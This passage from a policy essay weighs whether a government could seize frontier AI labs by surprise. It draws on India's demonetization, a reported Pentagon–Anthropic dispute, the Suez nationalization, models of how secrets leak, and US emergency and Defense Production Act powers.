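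The secrecy worked, and more than a billion people had only about four hours' notice. In theory, anyone with illicit cash would have to explain it to a bank or watch it become worthless. Surprise kept people from acting before the announcement, but they had more than seven weeks afterward, until the end of December, to deposit old notes. The Reserve Bank of India later reported that 99.3% of the notes had come back. Either people kept far less illicit wealth in cash than the government thought, or they found ways to pass it through the banks, and probably both.

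Chodorow-Reich and colleagues measured the harm by comparing districts according to how much of the old money they lost and how much of the new money they received. They tracked economic activity with employment surveys and the brightness of lights at night. They estimate that in the last quarter of 2016, employment, output and bank credit were each at least 2 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. The losses faded over the next few months.

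Secrecy probably made the losses worse. Printing enough replacement notes in advance would have risked revealing the plan, so the new ones arrived gradually over several months while people queued outside banks. Officials planning to seize AI labs would have a similar problem, because they couldn't openly hire the engineers or arrange the contracts needed to keep the models running the day after the seizure.

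The comparison with India is limited because a few companies are much easier to watch than a whole population, and a government could secure their data centers in days. Still, India's experience shows that keeping a policy secret does not guarantee its success.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

At the start of 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model the U.S. military used in its classified systems. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require "any lawful use" language in AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion.

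Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on Tuesday, February 24, and gave the company until Friday evening to agree. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* reported that the Pentagon was threatening either to cut ties and declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to invoke the DPA to force the company to adapt its model to the military's needs. The "supply chain risk" label would make other military suppliers certify that they weren't using Claude in their work. The threats seem inconsistent, since the Pentagon would have little reason to compel access to a model it considered too dangerous to use. A defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

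The threat of quick action under the Defense Production Act drew criticism from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, both Democrats. They warned that using the law against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

Anthropic was conciliatory in public after the meeting. It said it would adapt its usage policies but wouldn't drop the two prohibitions. On Thursday, a day before the deadline, it refused the Pentagon's terms. The government chose to blacklist the company rather than use the DPA. Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any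 business with the company.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that Anthropic sued on March 9. Hegseth had used two laws to label the company a supply-chain risk, so it had to fight in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin sided with Anthropic on March 26. The administration then withdrew the labels covered by her ruling and took steps to let government employees and contractors keep using Claude, according to Broadband Breakfast. But in Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused on April 8 to suspend the label under the other law, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

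The final rulings split the same way. In August, Lin found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She struck down the designation before her and blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security functions (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk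 Label*).

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. The full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work.

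### What one threatened lab shows

A credible threat from the government doesn't automatically cause a lab to do something drastic. Anthropic had three days between the ultimatum and the deadline, plenty of time to publish its weights or copy them abroad, but there is no public sign that it did either. It negotiated, refused, and went to court. It stayed in the United States through months of litigation, during which it says it lost billions of dollars in business. When the Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June, Anthropic switched them off within hours.

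But the Pentagon never threatened to take the company, so under either threat the shareholders would still have owned Anthropic, and Anthropic would still have held the weights. Publishing the weights would have ruined the business without stopping the blacklisting. A company that was about to lose everything would have much less to protect by behaving well.

Anthropic is also an unusual test case. It refused the Pentagon's terms because it worried about how people would use its model, and a company with that worry is unlikely to publish the model's weights. OpenAI and Meta have already published the weights of some models and might find it easier to do so again. Outsiders also can't see quiet hedging, such as keeping an extra backup in a foreign data center, the way they can see a lawsuit. Anthropic's restraint should therefore lower estimates of how likely a lab like Anthropic is to publish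 under pressure, but it should hardly change estimates of quiet hedging by any lab.

The courts may have been part of the reason for the restraint. Anthropic won its first ruling less than three weeks after suing, and a company with a decent chance in court has less need for desperate measures. A company wouldn't have that chance if a takeover were timed to finish before any judge could hear the case. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may also have weakened companies' legal recourse. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors more uncertain about what the government can treat as a supply chain risk.

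### What labs have said about leaving

The leading American labs have said very little in public about leaving the United States. The closest statement came in May 2023, when Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the AI rules then being drafted. He withdrew the remark within days, saying OpenAI had no plans to leave. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the remark as an example of resistance to regulation.

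The threat was weak in any case, because OpenAI could have stopped serving European customers without moving its headquarters, most of its researchers or its main data centers, all of which were in America. Leaving America would be much harder, for the reasons Redwood Research gave. Owners in other industries have tried to move assets or control out of a government's reach, and fear of this led the German and Dutch governments to intervene at Gazprom Germania and Nexperia. The American labs' silence is not evidence that they won't copy their weights abroad, since a lab planning to do so would have good reason to keep it secret.

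### Whether surprise would make labs hedge permanently

If labs protect themselves against takeovers they expect, they will also protect themselves when they think one could come without warning. If the government is known for acting by surprise, a quiet month doesn't reassure labs, so they have to prepare all the time. Secrecy would then lead labs to protect themselves earlier instead of preventing them from doing so.

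Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a lab puts the chance of a takeover at 5% a year. A hedge, such as a foreign affiliate with its own copy of the weights, would save the lab's owners 40 units if a takeover came. Keeping the hedge in place costs 1 unit a year, while setting it up in a hurry after a warning costs 3.

If the lab trusts the government to give notice, it waits. Its expected cost is 5% of 3, or 0.15 units a year, which is much less than the cost of a permanent hedge. If it expects no notice, waiting has an expected cost of 5% of 40, or 2 units a year, so it pays 1 unit to hedge now. Under either policy, the hedge is in place when the takeover comes. But under the policy of surprise, a copy of the weights has been abroad in all the years before the takeover, and someone might have stolen it.

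Surprise does work in this example against a lab that thinks a takeover is unlikely. If the lab puts the chance below 2.5% a year, the permanent hedge isn't worth its cost, and the state would find everything where it expected. So besides hiding its date and its orders, a government would have to keep labs from suspecting that it was willing to do this at all, which would be impossible after the first surprise takeover. Keen makes the same point about sudden taxes on wealth, arguing that once a government has imposed one, investors wonder what else it might do without warning. The North Carolina landowners are a real example of permanent hedging. Some of them cut their trees decades early because there were woodpeckers nearby, even though they had no date to worry about.

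Supporters of surprise can reply that hedging is expensive and hard to hide. A second data center abroad costs billions of dollars, and a lab that splits its staff between countries will probably work more slowly than its rivals. Investors and employees would ask why the lab was doing it. On this view, most labs would decide that the risk of a takeover didn't justify hedging, and officials would notice the few that hedged heavily and could respond long before any takeover.

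The reply is convincing about data centers and staff but much weaker about model weights. A lab may already keep a backup abroad for ordinary business reasons, and that alone would deny the state exclusive control. Officials could counter this only by controlling where weights go well before a takeover, and they could do that openly.

A government could also reduce what labs stand to lose. In 1995, the agency protecting North Carolina's woodpeckers began a program called Safe Harbor. Landowners who agreed to protect the birds they already had faced no new restrictions if more arrived. Lueck and Michael note that compensation would also make waiting more attractive to landowners. The equivalent for labs might be a law guaranteeing shareholders a fair price in any takeover, provided the lab had not moved or published the weights. The law would have to be difficult to repeal, because Kydland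 and Prescott's problem also applies to promises of payment. It would not restrain a founder who didn't want the government to have the model at any price.

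## What exactly is kept secret, and how long secrets last

Labs might protect themselves against a takeover years before anyone set a date for one, so a government that relies on secrecy has to decide which facts to hide. It can hide or publish each of five facts separately, namely the legal power to take over a lab, the existence of a plan to use that power, the plan's contents, its trigger, and the date. Premise 3 in the argument for surprise, that a government could keep its preparations from the labs until it acted, is much easier to satisfy for the date alone than for all five.

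### Five things a government might hide

The legal power is the hardest of the five to hide, since a lab's lawyers can read the statute book. But officials could hide an unusual interpretation of a public law, such as a memo concluding that the Defense Production Act lets the president take custody of model weights. Labs that thought a takeover was legally impossible would have little reason to prepare for one, so keeping the memo secret would help officials until they first used it. However, people can't challenge a rule they don't know about, or ask their representatives to repeal it. *Secret Law* (2018), an article in the Georgetown Law Journal, proposes several principles for reforming secret law, the first being that its scope should not be secret. Officials could still withhold some rules, but the public would know what kinds of rules they were withholding.

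Hiding that a plan exists helps only against labs that haven't already guessed that a takeover is likely. This secret also has to last longest. Officials have to stay quiet from their first meeting until the day of the seizure, possibly for many years if the plan is for an emergency that never comes.

The plan's contents include which data centers officials would enter first, which cloud accounts they would lock and who would run the labs the next morning. A lab that knew these details could copy its weights to somewhere the plan didn't reach, so keeping the contents secret is valuable. This secrecy is also fairly easy to defend, because officials can show the plan to a legislative committee without showing it to the labs. A less obvious drawback is that fewer people can point out mistakes in the plan.

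Announcing the trigger lets the public check that officials aren't acting on a whim. But it also tempts labs to hide what their models can do, and a lab that sees its own model nearing the threshold can roughly work out the date of the consolidation. A secret trigger is harder to game, but it deters nobody, because labs don't know what threshold to stay below.

Keeping the date secret matters most for preventing moves that take only hours, such as publishing weights. Hiding the date also does the least harm, because the secret needs to last only days or weeks, and the public loses little if it already knows that the power exists and the conditions for using it. Police likewise don't announce when they will search a house, although the law on searches is public.

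### Deep and shallow secrets

Secrets differ in whether outsiders know that something is being hidden. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) gives the example of an agency that holds photographs of detainee abuse. The photographs are a shallow secret if the public knows they exist but not what they show, and a deep secret if no outsider has any idea they exist. Pozen took the distinction from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who had applied it to private dealings such as contracts, and adapted it to state secrets.

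Outsiders can respond to a shallow secret because they know something is being withheld. They can demand disclosure, sue, or decide that the matter isn't worth pursuing. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy?* (2010) points out that it is difficult to file a freedom-of-information request for something you don't know exists.

Most real secrets fall in between. Pozen measures their depth by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out. A takeover plan known to 50 officials in one department is deeper than one known to 50 people spread across the executive, Congress and the courts.

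A government is keeping a shallow secret if it says publicly that it has plans for taking control of a frontier lab in an emergency but won't discuss the details or the timing. Presidential emergency action documents, the draft orders that American presidents keep ready for a catastrophe, are roughly this kind of secret. The secret is deep if the government never mentions the plan and denies having one.

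For the government, the only advantage of a deep secret over a shallow one is that labs that weren't already worried stay that way. A shallow secret can already hide the date and the contents. Pozen accepts that deep secrecy can be useful to whoever keeps the secret but finds it much harder to justify than ordinary secrecy, partly because it tends to have perverse consequences. The remedies in *Deep Secrecy* include consulting Congress and disclosing in general terms that a secret exists. A government could do both and still surprise the labs on the day of the consolidation.

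### The seizure of the Suez Canal Company

On the evening of July 26, 1956, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, told a crowd in Alexandria that he had nationalized the company that ran the Suez Canal. During the speech, his men took over its offices. The company was legally Egyptian, but its headquarters were in Paris and its shareholders were mainly French investors and the British government.

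Most of what we know about the planning of the Suez Canal's nationalization comes from one participant, an engineer named Ezzat Adel, who described it fifty years later. According to his account in Daily News Egypt's *The day Nasser nationalized the Suez Canal*, Nasser gave the job to an adviser, Mahmoud Younes, who called Adel and one other colleague into an office on July 24 and locked the door. They had about two days. They gathered around 30 men, told them nothing except to bring a few clothes, and drove them to a military base near the canal with drivers who didn't know the destination. The men learned their assignments at about 4 p.m. on the day of the takeover. They split up, went to the canal company's offices in three cities, and waited by the radio for Nasser to say "de Lesseps", the name of the canal's French founder. Nasser said it several times, in case they had missed it. At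 about seven they went in, unarmed, and found the offices mostly empty.

Adel's memory as an old man is not ideal evidence for who knew what, but other sources support the main points. Cyrus Schayegh's note to *Speech by President Nasser, Alexandria, July 26* (1956) also mentions the code word. BBC News' *The day Nasser nationalised the canal* (2006) also relies on Adel, and adds that Nasser had not told some of his ministers.

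A few others probably knew as well. The preamble of the *Decree of Gamal Abdel Nasser on the nationalisation of the Suez Canal* (1956) refers to advice from the State Council, and somebody had to print the decree in the official gazette. The idea also predated Adel's two days. *What's the Context?* (2016), an article on the British government's history blog, concludes that the takeover had clearly been in preparation for some time, and that since 1954 Egypt had been making demands meant to weaken the company.

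Foreign governments had partial information. On July 19, the United States had withdrawn its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and Nasser presented the nationalization as his reply. The American ambassador, Henry Byroade, knew that a speech was coming, and the day before it he predicted in a *Telegram From the Embassy in Egypt to the Department of State* (1956) that Nasser would end the American aid agency's operations in Egypt. In *Suez Crisis, 1956*, a study based on classified American records, Hill (1974) found that no one had expected Nasser to retaliate by nationalizing the canal.

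| | What outsiders knew before the speech |
|---|---|
| Legal power | Nothing, because Nasser created it by decree the same day |
| Existence of a plan | Nothing firm, though Egypt's hostility to the company was obvious |
| Contents | Nothing, and most of the men involved learned them that afternoon |
| Trigger | They knew of the American withdrawal but didn't see it as a trigger |
| Date | They knew when Nasser would speak, but not what the speech would start |

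Suez shows that a government can keep a takeover secret for two days if only a handful of people know about it. The secrecy also limited planning. Adel's group had only a few publications about the canal to work from, and BBC News reported that Adel didn't know where the company's headquarters were. The group still knew enough to occupy some offices at night, but officials who didn't know where an AI lab kept its weights would fail to secure the main thing they came for.

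The Suez Canal Company's right to run the waterway was publicly known to expire in 1968, twelve years after Egypt seized the canal. According to TIME's *Business Abroad*, the company had prepared by buying shares in some 700 corporations around the world, and its net assets came to at least $290 million without the canal. Nasser's decree claimed to freeze the company's property abroad as well as in Egypt, but TIME calculated that shareholders would receive $320 a share if the company liquidated, more than the $260 at which the shares had traded before the seizure. Surprise got Egypt the canal, but the known expiry date had given the owners plenty of time to move much of their other property. Model weights can also be moved, so they are more like the share portfolio than the canal.

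### A model of how secrets leak

A government taking over several AI labs would need more people than Nasser did, for longer. The best-known attempt to estimate how quickly such secrets come out is by Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, written to show that a faked moon landing or a suppressed cancer cure would soon have come to light. If N people know a secret and each has a probability p of exposing it in any year, the probability that it is out after t years is

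L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

The square brackets contain the chance that at least one of the N people leaks within a year, deliberately or by accident. Grimes treats this chance as a yearly rate, and the exponential converts it into the probability of a leak over a given period. The formula leaves out discovery by outsiders.

To estimate p, Grimes used three exposed secrets and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out. The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program lasted about six years and involved up to 30,000 people. The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, lasted 25 years after it became plainly unethical and involved up to 6,700 people. The FBI hid problems with its forensic science for six years, with about 500 people involved. The first two cases give a p of about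 4 in a million, and the third gives about 245 in a million. Grimes chose the lowest figure, 4.09 in a million, to favor the conspirators as much as possible.

The PRISM estimate is very generous because it counts the agency's entire staff of 30,000, and far fewer people must have known about the program. If 300 did, the same calculation gives a rate a hundred times higher, and if only 30 did, about a thousand times higher. The table applies all three rates to a takeover plan that takes a year to prepare.

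| People who know | Grimes's rate | 100 times higher | 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 2.0% | 16.9% |
| 200 | 0.08% | 7.6% | 42.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.41% | 28.5% | 62.6% |

The last figure is too low because the formula treats a probability as a rate, which caps the result at about 63% in one year, however many people know. At the highest rate, the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt) gives 98% for 1,000 people and 56% for 200. It changes the other figures less.

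In the worked example earlier, a secret plan did better than a seven-day open process if the chance of a leak was below about 29%, ignoring any loss of legitimacy. At Grimes's leak rate, every plan in the table is well below that threshold. At a hundred times that rate, a plan with 1,000 people is only just below it, and at a thousand times, even a plan with 200 people is above it. The case for secrecy therefore depends heavily on the leak rate, which nobody has measured for a plan of this kind.

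### What critics of the model found

Three days after the paper came out, a reader posting as nmrqip pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that some of the paper's curves fell over time, which is impossible because the chance that a secret has already been exposed can't go down. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced t × [1 − (1 − p)^N] with an integral that adds up the risk as N changes. The error affected only groups whose size changed, so the table above, which assumes a constant group size, stays the same.

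Another reader, Martin Robbins, objected in the same discussion that three cases were too few to support a general value of p, especially when one case gave a value more than fifty times higher than the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none, which is true but doesn't make them reliable. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) used the corrected formula but kept the original leak rate.

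Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that we can't count the secrets people have kept, so we can't know what share of secrets come out. Estimating p only from exposed cases probably makes it too high, while overcounting the people involved makes it too low, and we don't know which error is larger. Hagen also argues that many conspiracies need only temporary and imperfect secrecy. This supports the case for surprise, because a takeover plan needs to stay secret only until it succeeds.

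The corrected formula is the more useful one for a takeover, since most of the people involved could join late. Suppose 20 people plan for eleven months and 1,000 know for the final month. At the hundredfold rate, the chance of a leak over the year is about 3.5%, compared with 28.5% if all 1,000 had known from the start. Nearly four fifths of the 3.5% risk falls in the final month. A leak that late would leave labs too little time for some slower moves, but enough to publish their weights.

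By this estimate, telling Congress about the plan would add little risk. If 20 legislators and aides joined 50 planners and were no more likely to leak than anyone else, the yearly chance of a leak at the hundredfold rate would rise from 2.0% to 2.8%.

The longer officials keep a secret plan ready for an emergency, the more likely it is to be exposed. With 200 people and the hundredfold rate, the chance rises from 7.6% after one year to about 32% after five. A government that expected to wait that long might as well announce that the plan existed and hide only the parts that change, such as the date.

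### Why a takeover plan would leak faster

Grimes counts only leaks that expose a secret to the world. A takeover plan could fail because one engineer phoned a friend at a lab, even if no one else heard of it. For this reason alone, the original leak rate is far too low here. The model also assumes that most people involved are dedicated to keeping the secret. In a contested takeover, some officials would think the plan was wrong or illegal, and they might talk in the hope of stopping it. People on wartime projects such as the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, at least had a common enemy.

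The government would need lawyers to draft orders that could survive a challenge from several rich companies, and some of the lawyers would probably have doubts. It would also need people who could secure model weights and keep a large model running. Most of them work at the labs, used to work there, or have friends who do. To recruit them quietly, the government would have to ask people with ties to the labs to keep the secret, and everyone who turned down the job would still know about it.

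Cloud companies would have to help lock accounts and guard data centers. Google would be awkward to approach because it owns both a cloud business and a frontier lab. Officials could avoid this by giving cloud companies their orders at the last minute, but then the engineers would have no time to prepare.

People who know about the plan early could also trade on it. The Suez company's shares fell by almost a third after the seizure, from $260 to a low of $178, so betting against them beforehand would have been very profitable. Several frontier labs belong to listed companies or have listed investors, and unusual trading in their shares would attract reporters. Reporters who cover the White House and the labs are already good at finding drafts, as the early leak of the June executive order showed.

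Hagen notes, however, that some people keep secrets professionally, and that intelligence agencies seem to run covert operations all the time without regularly being exposed. They divide the work so that few people know the whole plan. Leaks also often fail to convince anyone. A lab that hears a takeover rumor every month may ignore the one that is true. These are good reasons to doubt the thousandfold rate for a small group of professionals, but they are less reassuring for a plan that needs hundreds of lawyers and machine-learning engineers.

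Premise 3 is therefore plausible for a few dozen people over a few weeks, and for a date that officials choose late. For hundreds of people over a year, the odds of keeping the secret are closer to even. Nasser's takeover of the Suez Canal did not test the premise, because even if all 30 men had known everything for the full two days, the thousandfold leak rate would give a leak chance of only about 0.06%.

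### Signals that reveal a plan without a leak

A lab could also infer the plan from things officials did openly. The government might advertise for engineers with security clearances who have run very large computing clusters. Officials might ask a lab for an inventory of every place it stores weights and everyone who holds the keys, or ask a cloud company which accounts belong to which lab. They might rent secure office space near a data center, or cancel routine meetings to avoid lying. Each of these acts has an innocent explanation, but several together might reveal the secret. Lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory.

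After the Suez nationalization, it was the staff who had plans to hide from the new managers. The decree threatened employees with imprisonment if they left their posts without permission. Less than two weeks later, according to BBC News, the managers noticed that some employees hadn't come back from their summer holidays and that foreign staff were selling their cars and furniture. They realized without any leak that the foreigners meant to walk out, and they went looking for new pilots to guide ships through the canal.

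Some invented numbers show how much a signal could tell a lab. Suppose it puts the chance of a takeover in the next month at 2%. Officials would demand a full inventory of its weights in 60% of the months before a takeover, but in only 5% of other months. When the demand arrives, the lab should raise its estimate to

(0.02 × 0.6) / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 20%

With the numbers from the earlier hedging example, hurriedly copying the weights abroad is worthwhile once the chance of a takeover passes 3/40, or 7.5%. One unusual request would be enough to raise a lab's estimate above that threshold.

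Officials could avoid this by making inventory requests routine. If they asked for inventories in half of all normal months, the same request would raise the lab's estimate only from 2% to 2.4%. The testing program in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill could make such requests routine, but because the law would be public, any lab that wanted a copy the government didn't know about would have a reason to make it before the first inventory.

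## Speed and emergency powers drafted in advance

Officials who doubt they can keep a takeover plan secret can still try to carry it out quickly. Four things have to happen. The president and a few advisers have to decide on the takeover. Lawyers have to give the decision legal force through an order or statute that binds the labs. Officials have to gain practical control of the weights, the computers and enough of the staff. Finally, the takeover has to survive court challenges, or the labs will get everything back.

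### What a finished draft saves

A pre-drafted order cuts the time needed to give a decision legal force from days to minutes. This shortens the preemption window most in a public emergency, when the labs can see a takeover coming as soon as officials can. Suppose lawyers need five days to write an order from scratch and officials need two days to secure the weights. After a public accident, a finished draft cuts the window from seven days to two. But if the government picks its own moment and nothing leaks, the lawyers can write the order before the labs suspect anything, and the window is two days with or without a finished draft.

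Drafting an order in advance does less to speed up the decision to use it. Officials can agree beforehand on who signs and what evidence they would want, but someone still has to judge whether a particular model is as dangerous as a test result suggests. That judgment may be the slowest part, and rushing it is risky. Having an order ready could also make a takeover seem like the obvious choice.

Drafting emergency powers in advance helps the government take practical control only if officials also find out where the weights are, line up engineers and rehearse. It helps in court if lawyers use the time to find a sound legal basis, but if no law allows the takeover, the president would only be able to break the law sooner.

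### The orders American presidents keep ready

American presidents have kept drafts of this kind since the 1950s, when officials under President Eisenhower wrote the first presidential emergency action documents as part of plans to keep the government running after a nuclear attack. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that collects records about them, the documents are executive orders, proclamations and messages to Congress, each written for a particular kind of emergency and ready to sign. Later administrations added drafts for other situations in which the government couldn't work normally.

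The drafts are classified and none has ever leaked, which is some evidence about how long officials can keep a secret. Suppose 50 people knew the contents at any given time over 65 years. At a thousand times Grimes's leak rate, the highest rate considered earlier, the drafts would almost certainly have leaked. At a hundred times Grimes's rate, the chance of no leak would be about 26%. But the people who handle the drafts are presumably loyal professionals, and few of them have friends at a company that the drafts threaten.

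Outsiders know about the modern documents mostly from a review that George W. Bush's staff began in 2004 and repeated in 2006 and 2008. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) describes more than 500 pages of records that Bush's presidential library released. The library withheld another 6,000 pages. The administration raised the number of documents from 48 to 56, and there is no sign that it withdrew any. There were still 56 in 2017.

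The released records give the subjects of some of the drafts, but not their text. At least one would have used Section 706 of the Communications Act, a wartime law that lets the president close or take control of "any facility or station for wire communication" during a war or the threat of one. The Bush administration seems to have added three more drafts on the same subject. A National Security Council official noted that the law was "very broad", and the Brennan Center worries that a president might apply it to the internet.

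Another draft apparently concerned suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's detention before a judge. According to a June 2008 memo, Justice Department lawyers were still revising it because of a recent Supreme Court opinion. The Brennan Center infers that this was *Boumediene v. Bush*, which confirmed that prisoners at Guantanamo Bay have that right. Other records concern limits on the use of passports. William Arkin, an expert on the documents, noticed that almost all the released material was about civilian agencies. He suspects that the military drafts are classified more highly.

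Drafts from earlier decades went further and would have authorized the detention of "dangerous persons", censorship of news reports, various forms of martial law, and a general warrant for searching and seizing people and property. Nobody outside the government knows whether today's drafts contain anything similar or whether any concern AI.

Congress apparently doesn't know either. The executive has to report even its most sensitive covert operations to at least a few members of Congress, but it doesn't have to report these drafts. The Brennan Center found no evidence that relevant committees had ever seen them, or that the Bush administration consulted Congress during its review.

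The documents were back in the news in the summer of 2026. For *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy*, Abramsky (2026) interviewed Mark Medish and Joel McCleary, who had worked in the Clinton and Carter White Houses. They feared that President Trump might declare an emergency around the November midterm elections and use the drafts to detain opponents or interfere with the vote. They had no evidence of a specific plan, and Medish called these "extreme scenarios". Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center also thought that Trump might declare an emergency, but expected courts to strike down plainly unconstitutional orders. Medish was less confident, because the damage might be done before judges ruled.

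### Are such drafts defensible?

The case for the documents is that after a nuclear strike there might be no Congress to consult and no time to find a lawyer. Orders written calmly over months and checked by several departments should contain fewer mistakes than orders written overnight by frightened people. The 2008 memo supports this, since officials noticed the law had changed and sent a draft back for revision. Secrecy can also be justified when an enemy could use the plans to disrupt the response.

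Supporters can add that a draft creates no power. The drafts based on the Communications Act would have relied on a law that Congress passed, so Abramsky goes too far in calling the documents extra-constitutional by definition. Once the president signed such an order, a judge could examine it like any other.

But some early drafts rested on broad claims of inherent presidential power, and because they were secret, nobody outside the executive could object. A draft based on a bad legal theory could go unchallenged for decades, then be used in an emergency when nobody had time to argue. Justice Robert Jackson raised a related worry in 1952, writing that the Constitution's framers probably suspected that "emergency powers would tend to kindle emergencies".

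These criticisms are about hiding the drafts from Congress and about what some of them would do. They are much weaker as objections to drafting orders in advance. A government could draft an order to take custody of model weights, base it on a public law, show it to a few congressional committees, and still be able to sign it within minutes. In the United States, the difficulty is finding a public law to base it on.

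### What the Defense Production Act reaches

Officials have threatened to use the Defense Production Act against an AI lab. When the Pentagon raised the Act in its dispute with Anthropic in February, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) examined what it would allow.

Title I contains the main powers to compel companies. One of them lets the government require a company to fill defense orders before any others. Applied to a lab, this would give the government first access to the same model that other customers use. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software, and it is legally secure.

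Title I also lets the president make companies accept and perform contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminum and copper. During the coronavirus pandemic, it redirected medical supplies and vaccines. But presidents have seldom used the allocation power since Korea, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, and courts have said little about its limits.

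Whether the government can force a company to accept an order depends largely on whether the company already supplies the product. Some agencies think they can compel orders for products a company doesn't ordinarily make, but Baker argues that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant that. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, the regulations let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply. A judge might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which courts are skeptical when officials claim vast powers based on vague wording. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

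Rozenshtein applied this distinction to two demands the Pentagon might have made. The first was for Claude without the contract terms that forbid certain uses. The government would say this was the same product on different terms, while Anthropic would say it had never sold an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favored the government. The second demand was that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its safeguards. That looks much more like a demand for a new product, and it might violate the First Amendment if training decisions count as speech.

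A demand for the weights themselves would fall somewhere between the two. The weights already exist, so the lab wouldn't have to build anything. But labs like Anthropic sell access to their best models and keep the weights, so they could argue that weights aren't something they supply. Even if the government won that argument, it would only get a copy, and the lab could still publish the original. An order forbidding publication would have to rest on the allocation power, and it isn't obvious that a power to distribute scarce goods includes a power to forbid giving something away.

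The original 1950 DPA had seven titles and went further than the current law, since Title II let the president requisition property. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, notes that Congress let Title II expire in 1953, along with the powers to control prices and wages and to settle labor disputes. A lab fighting a takeover would surely argue in court that Congress once granted this power and then let it expire.

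Title VII is more useful for preparation. It lets the government demand information, and the Biden administration used it in an executive order to make developers report on training runs, safety tests and who held model weights. That order was rescinded, but a president could issue another. The reports would help officials secure the weights in an emergency, but demanding them might also make a lab nervous.

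The DPA has also lapsed more than once, including from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new contracts that take priority over other customers' orders, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*, though they can arguably still place orders under some existing contracts. If officials had drafted an order in September 2025 that relied on Title I, they couldn't have used it to issue new priority contracts a month later.

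In August 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending bill, moved the Defense Production Act's expiry date from September 30 to December 11. Congress passed the bill by large majorities, and it became law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The administration kept using the act, and in October Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest recipient of the act's funds was a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. As of early December, a government that wanted to use Title I against a lab could count on having it for only a few more days.

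The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes that a few sections of the act don't expire. One of them lets the government review foreign investments in American companies, which could matter for a lab with foreign shareholders but wouldn't let officials take over the lab.

Congress may narrow the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would renew the act until 2031 but allow Title I priorities only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. This limit would be weaker than it seems, because a president can declare a national emergency just by signing a declaration. But the declaration would be public, so labs would see it.

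### Emergency economic powers and other laws

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block or prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It is quick to use. On November 14, 1979, President Carter froze Iranian government assets within hours of reports that Iran meant to withdraw its money from American banks. This is probably the clearest American case of a freeze order taking effect before the target could move its money.

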